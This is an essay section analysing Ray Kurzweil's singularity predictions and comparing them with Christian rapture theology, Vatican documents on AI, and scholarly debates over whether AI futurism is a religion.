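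In *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (2014), Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, argues that Kurzweil became a widely recognised thinker only after he adopted spiritual language. Cannon points to the titles of Kurzweil's books and their references to God, and acknowledges that Kurzweil may be an atheist or an agnostic. Cannon has the order of events right, but that doesn't show that the spiritual language caused the recognition. In the same books, Kurzweil also claimed that computers would soon match humans and that readers might not have to die, which would have attracted attention in any vocabulary.

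### Six epochs and a universe that wakes up

The larger claim became the frame of the next book. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides all history into six epochs, according to where information is stored and processed:

1. *Physics and chemistry*: in the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. *Biology and DNA*: in genes.
3. *Brains*: in patterns of neural activity.
4. *Technology*: in the designs of hardware and software.
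5. *The merger of human technology with human intelligence*: in minds that are partly biological and partly not. The singularity begins here.
6. *The universe wakes up*: in matter and energy at large, as intelligence spreads out from the earth and reorganises them to compute.

The first four epochs summarize the past. Someone else could have divided it differently, and a biologist might point out that bacteria still thrive without having left the second epoch. The fifth is a prediction. The sixth combines a prediction, that our descendants will turn much of the universe into computing material, with the metaphor of the universe waking up. A universe full of computers need not be one conscious thing, any more than a city full of awake people is itself awake. Vinge had also written of computers that "wake up", but he put the phrase in quotation marks and meant that they would become superhumanly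 intelligent.

Kurzweil's scheme also gives human beings a central place in the cosmos. In a 2001 essay, also called *The Singularity*, he describes the merger of human and machine intelligence as "the cutting edge of evolution on our planet", and perhaps of the evolution of intelligence anywhere, because there is no sign that it has happened elsewhere. The reasoning has some force, since we might expect to see the engineering of an older civilisation that had reached the sixth epoch nearby. But we would also see no such engineering if the sixth epoch were impossible.

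Kurzweil explicitly links evolution to God. In *Ray Kurzweil Extended Interview*, from the American public television programme Religion & Ethics NewsWeekly, he calls biological and technological evolution "a spiritual process" in which entities become "more godlike, never reaching that ideal but moving in that direction exponentially". He argues in the 2005 book that evolution moves towards God because it produces more and more knowledge, beauty, creativity and love, all of which the monotheistic traditions describe God as having without limit.

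This is a claim about ultimate meaning, and the word "exponentially" doesn't support it. A quantity that doubles every year is still infinitely far from infinity after a thousand doublings, and anything that grows without stopping moves towards infinity in the same sense. The conclusion depends on the first premise, that love and beauty increase along with computing power. Kurzweil provides many graphs showing the growth of computing power, but none showing an increase in love.

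Kurzweil goes further in a conversation with Bill Gates printed in the same book, where the two agree that the world needs a new religion. Kurzweil says a main role of traditional religion was to make sense of death when nobody could do anything about it. His new religion would take its respect for consciousness from traditional religion and its regard for knowledge from the arts and sciences, and it would have no charismatic leader. Gates asks whether it has a God. Kurzweil answers that it doesn't yet but will, once intelligence has filled the universe and woken it up. The exchange is playful, but it matches what he seriously argues elsewhere in the book, where he also denies that being a singularitarian is a matter of faith.

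Some readers have read more religion into Kurzweil's account than it contains. *Book review* (2014) finds "a universal will at work within technology" in his six epochs and suggests that the last could be called "godhood" for the intelligences that survive. "Godhood" is a fair paraphrase, but the will is the reviewer's addition, because Kurzweil explains the acceleration of technology by feedback, in which each generation of tools helps build the next.

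### The plan to bring back his father

Kurzweil's father Fredric, a composer and conductor, died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his father's letters, music and papers. He has said, most publicly in the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009), that he wants to use them, along with his own memories, to recreate his father with AI. In the 2024 sequel to *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes a first step, a chatbot that answered his questions with passages his father had written.

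The plan's plausibility depends on what "recreate" means. A program that talks like Fredric Kurzweil is a modest prediction, and the chatbot already goes some way towards it. It is a stronger claim that the program would be conscious, and a stronger one still that it would *be* Fredric Kurzweil. Ray Kurzweil's own writing on identity counts against this last claim. In the 2005 book he concludes that an exact copy of a living person would be somebody else, since both could go on to lead separate lives. He puts more trust in replacing a brain gradually, as Moravec's surgeon does, but this is impossible for a man who died in 1970. The letters and scores also contain far less information than a brain scan, and a great many different minds could have produced them, so the closest the plan comes to resurrecting the father is to give his son company.

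### The same dates in 2024

Kurzweil has barely changed his dates. In his 2005 question-and-answer piece *So what is the singularity?*, he wrote that machine intelligence would match human intelligence within 25 years, which fits the more exact date of 2029 he gives elsewhere. He puts the singularity itself at 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence produced in a single year to be a billion times all human intelligence in 2005. He still held to 2045 in 2022, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, and he kept both dates in the 2024 book.

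The 2024 subtitle, *When We Merge with AI*, drops the language of transcendence used in the 2005 one, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and sounds more like a company announcement. The promise is as large as before. Smith, in a review also titled *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that people under eighty and in good health have the potential to live forever, and that by the 2030s they will be able to extend the brain's neocortex into the cloud. The 2024 book also keeps the six epochs.

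The publisher's sample of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* opens with praise from other technologists, some of it more devout than Kurzweil himself. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, calls him "the greatest oracle of our digital age" and the book "a survival guide". He says it will decide whether readers surf on top of the "tsunami of change" or are crushed by it. Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level machines was 24 years away in 2005 and five years away when the sequel came out, so its readers will soon be able to check the prediction.

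## How closely singularity hopes match the Christian rapture

Most people who read *The Singularity Is Near* when it came out in 2005 could expect to live until 2045, the year it predicts for the singularity. Readers of Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* were in much the same position in 1970, because Lindsey thought the return of Christ, and everything leading up to it, could happen by about 1988. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) compares the two books in detail.

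Robert Geraci and other scholars had compared AI futurism with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, but Ronald Cole-Turner, who teaches theology at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, wanted to use books that American Christians were buying. Besides Lindsey, he chose two milder evangelical pastors, Rick Warren, who wrote *The Purpose Driven Life*, and Rob Bell, who wrote *Love Wins*. He estimates that the three have sold perhaps 100 million books between them. He compares each writer with Kurzweil on what will change, what will cause the change, and whether it will come in stages.

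### Two timetables

Cole-Turner gives the stages that Lindsey and Kurzweil expect. In order of time, they are:

| Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| The founding of Israel in 1948 and the crises after it | Faster and faster advances in computing |
| The rapture of believers | The uploading of human minds |
| Seven years of tribulation, calm at first under the Antichrist, then violent | The singularity, when superhuman intelligence takes over invention |
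| The return of Christ, and the resurrection and judgement of the dead | The spread of intelligence through the matter of our region of the cosmos |
| A thousand years of peace, ending in a revolt | Possibly, the departure of that intelligence for a new universe |
| A new heaven and a new earth | A whole universe full of intelligence, which then makes others |

According to Cole-Turner, the two men agree that the changes will come within a generation, that they will have distinct stages, and that people can know the stages in advance. The last two similarities are weak, because they apply to anyone who predicts a series of events.

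The sequences also follow different courses. Lindsey's world gets worse until Christ rescues it, has a thousand years of peace, relapses, and finally disintegrates so that Christ can rebuild it. Kurzweil's world improves steadily, with no Antichrist or tribulation. The rows of the table match only at the start and end, where both men say that the process has already begun and that it will end by transforming the universe.

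### Forty years from 1948, and forty from 2005

Lindsey's date came from a verse in Matthew's gospel, in which Jesus says that "this generation" will not pass away until all these things take place. Lindsey reasoned as follows:

1. The generation in question is the one that sees the signs of the end.
2. The chief sign is the rebirth of Israel, which happened in 1948.
3. A generation lasts about 40 years.
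4. So everything could take place by about 1948 + 40 = 1988.

Since the rapture comes before seven years of tribulation, it had to happen by about 1981, 11 years after the book came out. Lindsey hedged with "or so" and "if this is a correct deduction", but his date of 1988 is now 38 years in the past. Taking a generation to mean a whole human life, which Psalm 90 puts at seventy or eighty years, would move the deadline to 2018 or 2028.

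Kurzweil's 2045 is also forty years from its starting point, but he counted from the publication of his own book. Both men put the event close enough for their readers to hope to see it, and this similarity may help explain why both books sold well.

Lindsey's failure counts against his interpretation of Matthew, but it isn't evidence about whether Kurzweil's date of 2045 is right, because no interpretation of Matthew affects the price of computing. Anyone can also test Kurzweil's curves well before 2045 by checking whether computing power is still doubling on schedule. Lindsey also cited evidence, writing in 1970 that current events were fitting the predicted pattern, but news from the Middle East can fit many patterns.

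The comparison is more useful for predicting what believers will do if the expected date passes without a singularity. Cole-Turner recalls that the first Christians expected the general resurrection within a few decades, and that their successors revised their beliefs when it did not come. He sees a similar adjustment in the shift from Lindsey to Warren, who summarises Jesus as telling his followers that the details of his return are "none of your business". Cole-Turner leaves open whether singularity believers will also revise their beliefs.

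The singularity, like the rapture, is also supposed to be sudden. Wesley J. Smith, a conservative writer on bioethics, lists eight parallels between the two in First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, beginning with the claim that both are supposed to occur "at a specific moment in time". He published it in May 2011, the day before the date on which the radio preacher Harold Camping had told his followers to expect the rapture, and warned transhumanists who were laughing at them that their own beliefs were open to the same ridicule.

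The rapture is sudden, but the singularity is less clearly so. Vinge wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye", which sounds very like Paul's "twinkling of an eye" in 1 Corinthians 15, though it is also an ordinary idiom. Kurzweil gives a date, 2045, but describes no sudden moment, because the date is a point on a smooth curve and people would have been merging with their machines for years beforehand. Darby's doctrine sets no date for the rapture. Lindsey also repeats that only God knows the day, which is hard to reconcile with his calculations about when it will happen.

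### Who goes and who stays

A close match with the rapture in particular should divide people into those who are taken and those who are left behind.

Kurzweil's version of the singularity mostly doesn't match the rapture. Bible Portal's *Ray Kurzweil’s “Singularity” and Biblical Eschatology*, a popular Christian comparison, lists the saved as those who believe in Jesus in biblical eschatology and all of humanity with access to technology in Kurzweil's singularity. Kurzweil expects new technologies to become cheap enough for nearly everyone, though access could otherwise divide people as sharply as belief does.

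The division is much clearer in Moravec's *Robot*. He expects our artificial descendants to grow away from us until their activities may become incompatible with the earth's continued existence. A being that fails to keep up with its neighbours will probably be eaten by them, and they will use its matter, energy and useful thoughts. Moravec thinks this may be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on "slow Earth" before transforming themselves. So one group leaves and flourishes while a catastrophe overtakes those who remain, much as in the *Left Behind* novels, with late adopters in place of unbelievers.

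But in Moravec's account, anyone who is willing can go, and no one selects them. Those who stay behind suffer because they are in the way, whereas Lindsey's tribulation is part of God's plan for a sinful world. Believing in the singularity would not protect anyone either, since a superintelligence that wiped out humanity would kill believers too.

Kurzweil does mention one departure, a scenario called "transcension" that he borrows from the futurist John Smart. In it, a civilisation fills its part of the universe with intelligence, then creates a new universe and leaves the old one. Cole-Turner remarks that Lindsey's rapture "comes to mind". But this civilisation builds its own exit and leaves after reaching its paradise, while Lindsey's believers have to leave because a disaster is about to start.

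### New bodies, and the dead who would need them

Lindsey writes enthusiastically that the new bodies will not age, hurt or decay, and that people who dislike their present face or figure will get a better one. He adds that we will be able to eat, and he seems to think we won't gain weight. Smith's list also includes glorified, immortal bodies, and most transhumanists would be happy with the kind of body Lindsey describes.

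Uploading is a poorer match. As an example of a glorified body, Smith cites the biologist Lee Silver, who imagined that technology would one day turn us into purely mental beings, but such beings would have no bodies. Lindsey also says that the raptured will change in essence while still looking enough like themselves for others to recognise them. Cole-Turner is amused that a Protestant writer echoes the Catholic doctrine of the mass, in which the bread changes its substance but keeps its appearance. Moravec's account of uploading reverses this, because the essence, which for him is a pattern, stays the same while everything that anyone could see or touch is replaceable.

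The hope of mind uploading is closer to Christian teaching on death and resurrection than to the rapture. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation, published an article arguing that transhumanist plans follow the Christian order of events, in which the soul leaves a failing body, waits without one, and then rises in a glorified form. An uploaded mind that waits in storage for a better body would go through the same steps. Bell describes these steps when he writes that the dead are now with God "but without a body", and official Catholic teaching is similar. In Darby's rapture, living believers skip the first two steps because they never die or leave their bodies.

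A body that its owner can keep repairing also differs from one that cannot die. Kurzweil writes that after the singularity "our mortality will be in our own hands", which leaves death possible. According to Cole-Turner, he also says that the singularity "does not achieve infinite levels" of computation, or of anything else measurable, even if its powers look infinite to us.

The parallel is weakest in the treatment of the dead. In Darby's scheme dead believers rise first, and in Lindsey's everyone who has ever lived eventually rises for judgement. The singularity is mainly for people who are still alive when it comes. Kurzweil's hope of recreating his father and Moravec's idea of simulating the past are exceptions, but the first depends on boxes of papers of a kind that hardly anyone in history has left behind. The Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation, estimates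 that about 117 billion people have been born. Roughly 8 billion are alive now, so a singularity that made all of them immortal would still exclude about 93 per cent of the people ever born.

### A universe made over

The most striking resemblance is the scale of the ending. Lindsey takes a verse in 2 Peter, about the elements melting in intense heat, to mean that Christ will "loose" the atoms of our galaxy and put them back together as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil expects our descendants to reorganise matter and energy throughout the universe so that they can perform computation. Few other writers describe the transformation of the cosmos in so much detail. The Catholic Church also expects a new universe, but Cole-Turner points out that its Catechism contains almost no description of it.

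Cole-Turner slightly overstates the case when he says that for both men the change extends to the fundamental parameters of physics. Turning a planet into a computer does not change the laws of physics. Kurzweil's descendants might be able to choose different laws only if they could make new universes, as he also speculates.

The two endings also differ in purpose. Lindsey's new earth is a home where people who no longer have sinful natures live in the presence of God, while Kurzweil's universe is for thinking. Smith adds that both visions restore Eden. In the Christian vision the lion lies down with the lamb, and some transhumanists say technology will "uplift" animals into moral agents. Smith reports hearing the transhumanist George Dvorsky propose putting the animals' enhanced minds into computers.

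Most Christians who have never accepted the rapture also expect a new creation, so this resemblance is to Christian hope in general. The same is true of three other items on Smith's list: the defeat of death, a new age and universal peace. The last two also appear in many secular utopias.

### What theologians find missing

Theologians usually concede that singularity hopes resemble the Christian rapture, but say the technological version lacks a judge, grace, moral change, and a salvation that has already begun. They also object that it puts human makers in God's place.

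Judgement matters to Christian theologians because of the people history has treated badly. In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, contrasts "transhumanist triumphalism" with the cross, which draws attention to history's victims. It argues that progress within history alone risks "trampling over the corpses of the defeated", and that history cannot reach its fulfilment without justice for them. In Kurzweil's scheme the universe wakes up, but the murdered stay dead and their murderers go unjudged. A singularitarian could reply that nobody can do anything for the dead, and that helping the living is better than nothing. Whether that reply works depends on whether there is a God who can raise the dead, which is what the two sides originally disagreed about.

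The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, in a post on his blog, Patheos' *H+ 2*, uses two Latin words to distinguish futures by where they come from. *Futurum* grows out of what is already here, as an oak grows out of an acorn, while *adventus* comes from God and transforms the present. Transhumanists hope for the first and Christians for the second, because for Peters redemption is "a gift of divine grace, not the achievement of human technology". He doesn't conclude that Christians must reject transhumanism, and he notes that some have embraced it.

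Cole-Turner sees the replacement of God with human makers as the main difference between Kurzweil and the evangelicals, but warns against overstating it. In Kurzweil's story, people build the first machines, but their direct role then recedes and only a superhuman intelligence can finish the work. Someone who received a deathless body from that intelligence would be getting something no human could make or had earned, which is at least a little like grace. But people would have built this godlike intelligence, which Cole-Turner calls "as much an effect as a cause", whereas the evangelicals' God is there from the beginning.

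Warren tells his readers, "You are a work in progress", which Cole-Turner compares with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that transhumanists regard human nature as "a work-in-progress, a half-baked beginning". But Warren is talking about moral character. He thinks that God uses the trials of a whole lifetime to make people godly, and that the wish to become a god is Satan's oldest temptation. Bell says that people need new hearts before they could "handle heaven". Neither thinks that a better brain would help much, and it is hard to see why it would, since a cruel man with a million-year lifespan could be cruel for longer. Kurzweil expects love to increase with intelligence, but as a by-product of growth that doesn't require anyone to repent.

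The last difference is that Kurzweil has no equivalent of Easter. Christians believe that the new creation has already begun, because one man has risen from the dead. Peters calls Easter the "prolepsis", or advance instance, of the new creation. Cole-Turner says this hope points two ways, since Christ has come and will come again. Kurzweil can also say that his process has started, dating it to the beginning of the universe, but no one has yet gone through an upload and told others about it.

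Three other theologians set the two hopes against each other. Brent Waters, in an essay for a 2011 collection that Cole-Turner edited, calls Christianity and transhumanism "contending salvific religions", meaning rivals that both offer salvation. Noreen Herzfeld, who works in both theology and computer science, contrasts "cybernetic immortality" with Christian resurrection. Michael Burdett's *Eschatology and the Technological Future* (2015) traces technological dreams back through utopias and science fiction, and answers transhumanism with the idea of a future that rests on God's promise.

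### Rome and the Tower of Babel

The Catholic Church does not teach the rapture, so the Vatican has had little reason to compare the singularity to it, as the joke does. In its recent documents on AI, the Vatican instead compares hope in technology to idolatry. In *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), two Vatican departments warn that people who turn to AI as an "Other" greater than themselves risk creating a substitute for God. They add that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which could not speak, and that people who worship it are really worshipping humanity.

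The International Theological Commission calls the transhumanist goal an "immanent immortality", one that stays inside this world, and considers the search for it "both naive and arrogant". It also describes a "virtual God" that claims to save humanity by technological performance, and says people need "a saving relationship", not an evolutionary leap. The commission observes that transhumanist manifestos hardly refer to prayer. This is a good argument against equating the two hopes, since a Christian awaiting Christ's return can pray to him in the meantime.

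Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. It is about AI, and an OSV News report of the same name says that he opens with a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city "in which God and humanity dwell together". An encyclical has far more authority than the earlier texts. A commentary, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, stresses that the encyclical carries the full weight of papal social teaching, whereas an earlier document came from Vatican departments.

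The Babel story fits Kurzweil better than the rapture does in one respect, because its builders want to reach heaven through their own work, while raptured believers do nothing to bring about their departure. At the launch of the encyclical, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández (2026), who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, drew a related distinction between some forms of posthumanism, which even suggest replacing humanity, and some forms of transhumanism, which invite people to anticipate a life in paradise.

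### Would postmillennialism fit better?

Darby's followers think the world is getting worse and only Christ can stop it. Lindsey sees technology as part of the problem because it magnifies the damage sinful people do. Kurzweil is closer to the postmillennialists. Like them, he expects people to improve the world step by step before a being he is willing to call God appears.

Cole-Turner's findings also suggest a postmillennial reading, though he does not use the word. He places Kurzweil nearer to Warren and Bell than to Lindsey because Kurzweil is confident that the story ends well. Bell also thinks that God wants human partners in transforming this world. Cole-Turner describes liberal Protestants before the First World War who hoped so strongly for social progress that some of them stopped expecting personal immortality. Kurzweil shares their optimism about progress but does expect personal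 immortality.

Catholic theologians had a similar argument in the middle of the twentieth century. Incarnationists held that human work in history helps to prepare the kingdom of God, while their opponents expected it to come from outside history. Paura (2019), in *A Rapture of the Nerds?*, pays particular attention to the incarnationist view when he compares transhumanist eschatology with the Parousia, the second coming of Christ. This is sensible because a kingdom that people help to build is easier to compare with an engineering project than one that arrives without them.

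In the 2008 article *The Singularity*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman places Kurzweil in a line of thought about human self-deification that runs from Paul and Luther to Hegel. For Hegel, God becomes fully actual only as humanity reaches absolute consciousness. Kurzweil also thinks God becomes actual through history, but Zimmerman notes that he assigns this role to our posthuman offspring and leaves it unclear what happens to *Homo sapiens* in the meantime. In holding that God becomes actual through history, Kurzweil is closer to Hegel than to Darby or the postmillennialists, for whom God has always existed.

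Postmillennialism is a poor match for the singularity's sudden break and new bodies, because its golden age comes gradually and its citizens go on dying until Christ returns. It also doesn't fit Vinge, who did not know whether things would turn out well. Cole-Turner thinks that Vinge, who imagines superhuman powers that may or may not be benevolent, is the most obvious secular counterpart to Lindsey, whose humans are swept up in a war between God and Satan that they cannot control. Unlike Vinge, however, Lindsey is certain of the outcome.

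Catholic teaching rejects both timetables. The Catechism condemns millenarianism even in modified forms, and says that the Antichrist's deception begins to take shape whenever someone claims to fulfil within history a hope that can only come true beyond it.

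## What scholars mean when they call AI futurism a religion

The comparison with Darby and Lindsey leaves open whether belief in the singularity is a religion, because a story can resemble the rapture without being a religion, and most religions have no rapture. The answer depends on the definition of religion, which scholars have never agreed on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* describes the two main views. Either religions have an essence, a set of properties that all religions and only religions share, or their properties merely overlap, like the features of faces in a family.

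### Gods, functions and family resemblance

The oldest test of whether something is a religion looks at what its followers believe. In 1871 the anthropologist E. B. Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings, and many people would still say that a religion must involve gods or something else supernatural. Singularity belief fails this test. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be a physical object built by engineers, and even the God whom Kurzweil expects at the end of history would be made of computing matter. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012) quotes the transhumanist Gregory Jordan, who wants his movement to define itself as a religion and tries to get round this problem. Jordan says that transhumanism allows for beings that are "supernatural" in the sense of having the fullest powers possible in nature, but such beings would still be natural.

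Tylor's definition fits Confucianism poorly, though most lists of world religions include it. *Defining religion polythetically* (2022), a SelfAwarePatterns blog post on the Stanford entry, explains that widening the definition to cover any beliefs that lead to a distinct way of life would include Confucianism, but also Stoicism, Communism, capitalism and humanism.

Some of this breadth is deliberate in functional definitions, which classify a belief as religious by what it does for people, whatever its content: whether it gives their lives meaning, binds them into a community and consoles them for suffering and death. By this test, the forecast of a singularity can be a religion for one person and not for another. It gave the young Yudkowsky his life's work, and it gives Kurzweil some hope about his dead father. Vinge found it more frightening than consoling. In 2012 Tirosh-Samuelson put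 the number of transhumanists at about 5,000 worldwide, so most of Kurzweil's readers had presumably not joined any transhumanist community.

Marxism passes the functional test more easily. A committed member of a Communist party in the 1930s had a theory of where history was going, weekly meetings, comrades to rely on, and a reason to think his sacrifices were worth it. Football does fairly well too. Supporters have a calendar, a community and songs they sing together, and some ask their families to scatter their ashes at the ground. In 1998 fans in the Argentine city of Rosario founded a Church of Maradona, though it is at least partly a joke. Football does less well at providing consolation, since the supporters of most clubs would say it mainly brings them disappointment.

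A functional definition of religion can exclude football by requiring a religion to answer ultimate questions, such as what life is for and what happens to the dead. Marxism and Kurzweil both answer these questions, though Marxism's answer about the dead is bleak. But under this definition, calling the singularity a religion means only that it is a comprehensive outlook that people live by, which is equally true of secular humanism. This is no evidence that the outlook is false or irrational. Critics who use the word to make that accusation are usually thinking of gods and miracles, and the singularity isn't a religion by that definition. It also isn't one under the "mixed" definitions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Concept of Religion* mentions, which require the right content as well as the right function.

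The family-resemblance approach drops the search for one decisive property. Tirosh-Samuelson takes a list of typical features from the scholar Gregory Alles, and it is easy to run singularity belief down the list next to the two hard cases:

| Typical feature | Singularity belief | A Communist party | A football club's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernatural beings | No | No | No |
| Sacred things set apart from ordinary ones | Hardly | Somewhat (Lenin's tomb) | Somewhat (the pitch, the shirt) |
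| Rituals | Few | Yes | Yes |
| Moral code | Somewhat | Yes | Hardly |
| Awe and similar feelings | For some | For some | For some |
| Prayer | No | No | Not to the club |
| Comprehensive worldview | Yes | Yes | No |
| Way of life based on it | For some | Yes | For some |
| Group that promotes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other people would fill in some of the cells differently, but it would be hard to make singularity belief look more like a religion than Communism does. Singularity belief has a worldview, which football lacks, but it doesn't have football's rituals. Tirosh-Samuelson more or less concedes the lack of rituals when she predicts that transhumanism will "eventually" develop its own. The approach also doesn't specify how much resemblance is enough to count as a religion. Anything resembles anything else in some respect, so someone still has to decide which resemblances matter, and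 for what purpose.

Some scholars would abandon the word "religion". They think Europeans developed the concept from their own conflicts, above all the Reformation, and then imposed it on other cultures. On that view, the useful question is which features belief in the singularity shares with which traditions.

### Geraci's four features

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College in New York, compares popular books about AI with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) names three elements of early apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His 2010 book of the same name, as quoted by Cole-Turner, adds a dualistic view of the world before these three. In the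 resulting sequence, the world is divided into a good part and a bad part, people suffer because they are stuck in the bad part, a new world ends the division, and people need new bodies to enter it.

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds the dualism in how Moravec and Kurzweil separate mind from body and treat the body as a drag on the mind. *Mind Children* fits this well, since Moravec's surgeon discards everything except a pattern. But the dualism of Revelation is moral, with God's armies fighting Satan's and everyone on one side or the other. Moravec objects to protein because it is slow and perishable, not because it is evil. He also thinks a mind needs some kind of matter to run on, which makes him a materialist. The opposition between mind and body hardly appears in Vinge, and two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence keep the human brain and improve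 it.

As evidence of alienation, Geraci cites Moravec's complaint that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst thing about dying. But most people dislike dying, so the complaint doesn't distinguish apocalyptic thinkers from anyone else. 4 Ezra, written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, asks why God let his people suffer while their oppressors prospered. Kurzweil, who has prospered and thinks history is going well, is alienated from his lifespan rather than his society.

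The transcendent new world is the closest match. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that the "dumb" matter of the universe will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the Christian and AI visions both have two stages. Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem appears, and robots provide an earthly paradise before machine minds spread through the cosmos. They call the influence "obvious". Christian influence is possible, but Moravec also has a practical reason for his two stages, because robots would have to work for people for a while before they could outgrow them. The second stages also differ, since Revelation's benefits the people who enjoyed the first, whereas Moravec's robots may end up consuming those who stay where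 they are.

Purified bodies appear too, though in an odd form. Kurzweil predicts bodies that will be "morphable projections of our intelligence", some virtual and some made of swarms of tiny robots. His uploaded people would change bodies like clothes, whereas Paul expected each believer to receive one glorified body and keep it. Geraci himself points out that the British engineer Kevin Warwick wants to add computers to the human body, not to leave it.

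The four features therefore suit Moravec and Kurzweil much better than they suit Good or Vinge, partly because of how Geraci chose his texts. He uses the label "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science that promises immortality by uploading and the resurrection of the dead, so it is unsurprising that these books resemble apocalypses. It is more interesting that they reached so many readers. The label also excludes most warnings about human extinction. In an extract that ThePrint published from a later book, Geraci says that the usual Hollywood "apocalypse" is only eschatological, because the world ends and no better one begins. The same would apply to a forecast that superintelligent machines will kill everybody.

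### Missionary books and novels

Geraci thinks these ideas spread through literature, much as a missionary religion does. Popular science lends them scientific authority, and science fiction makes them familiar enough that some readers may join transhumanist groups. In the early 1970s Robert Ettinger, who founded the movement to freeze the dead for later revival, openly hoped that poets and novelists would help "pave the way for superman". Moravec first published on uploading in 1978, in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, and by 2009 *Rolling Stone* was profiling Kurzweil. In Religion Dispatches' *The Cult of Kurzweil*, Geraci calls *Mind Children* and *The Singularity Is Near* "sacred books".

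His article *There and Back Again* argues that science fiction rejected the promise of uploaded immortality in the 1980s and returned to it in the twenty-first century. He calls these stories "authentic fakes", a term the historian of religions David Chidester uses for fraudulent practices that nevertheless serve real religious functions. Chidester applies the term broadly, including to baseball and Coca-Cola. "Fraudulent" is a strong word for a forecast, and using it would require looking at the evidence for uploading.

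The novels are unusual religious tracts. In Stross's *Accelerando*, machines use uploaded human minds as currency, and Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* centres on the murder of a man whose friends can restore him from a backup. Geraci knows that both writers look for what might go wrong, but his claim is about the books' effect, not the writers' intentions. The best evidence for such an effect is Yudkowsky, who dated his conversion to one page of a Vinge collection. Ted Newcomb, the reader on the WELL, is weaker evidence because he still didn't expect a singularity. In Geraci's survey, 30 per cent of the robotics enthusiasts who answered had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, but this doesn't show that the books converted them.

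### Where the hopes came from

Geraci's strongest claim, made in the 2010 book, is that Apocalyptic AI "directly borrows its sacred worldview" from apocalyptic Judaism and Christianity. The four features alone can't establish this borrowing, since two people may reach similar hopes independently.

He uses Japan as a sort of control group. When industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. Shinto allows for a sacred power in trees, rocks and manufactured things, so people could accept a robot as a partner in this world without expecting it to help them escape to another. This suggests that a country's religion affects how its people receive robots. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, and welcoming factory robots is not directly comparable to theorizing about uploading minds.

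The biographies give mixed evidence of religious inheritance. Kurzweil's parents were Jewish refugees who sent him to a Unitarian church, where he learned about many religions but probably not much about Revelation. The clearest inheritance that Tirosh-Samuelson reports comes from Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox ascetic who taught that people should unite to raise the dead by scientific means. The Russian Transhumanist Association adopted his view in its declaration. She thinks Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology, though he hopes for something similar.

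Tirosh-Samuelson, who teaches modern Judaism at Arizona State University, calls transhumanism a hybrid that makes religious themes secular and also gives technology the power to save. She separates two strands. She considers the first, enhancing people now with drugs, implants and gene therapy, straightforwardly secular. The second looks forward to immortality in computers, and she finds it full of religious themes. She traces the whole movement to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wanted a "religion without revelation", and to his friends J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, both members of the Communist Party of Great Britain. Bernal, a devout Catholic as a boy, gave his 1929 book about mechanical bodies the title *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, the traditional Christian list of the soul's enemies.

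Her case that transhumanism "functions as a religion" is weaker than her historical account. She bases it partly on shared features such as the pursuit of perfection, concern about poverty and sickness, and a belief that the future must be better than the past. Reforming political parties also have the first two. The third isn't typical of religions, and Darby believed the world would get worse until Christ returned. She also cites the sociologist Amarnath Amarasingam, who argues that futurology is a new religious movement with charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and a vision of salvation. He says such movements usually claim secret or lost knowledge and tend to collapse when their leader dies or is discredited. But Kurzweil publishes his ideas in books anyone can buy, and the idea of the singularity was circulating before he took it up, so it may not depend on him.

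The German scholar of religion Oliver Krüger finds many parallels between AI futurism and religion in *Virtual Immortality* (published in German in 2004 and in English in 2021), but he declines to classify it as one. He instead places Moravec, Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler in a longer line of thought about progress, running from the Enlightenment through theories of evolution, the physics of entropy, eugenics and plans to colonise space. He also rejects the popular view that their wish to leave the body is Gnostic. He traces their discontent to "Promethean shame" rather than to anything Christian. The philosopher Günther Anders used that term for the inferiority people feel beside machines that are more perfect and more durable than they are. It fits Moravec's complaints about slow, forgetful brains better than sin does. Krüger also notes the commercial side, calling the future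 an "inexhaustible and very profitable resource".

The line of descent that Krüger traces includes the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought evolution was heading for a final union of minds that he called the Omega Point. Tipler took over the name, and he also co-wrote the cosmology book that Vinge cites. So a Christian idea reached the edges of singularity thought, although Vinge used the book for its physics.

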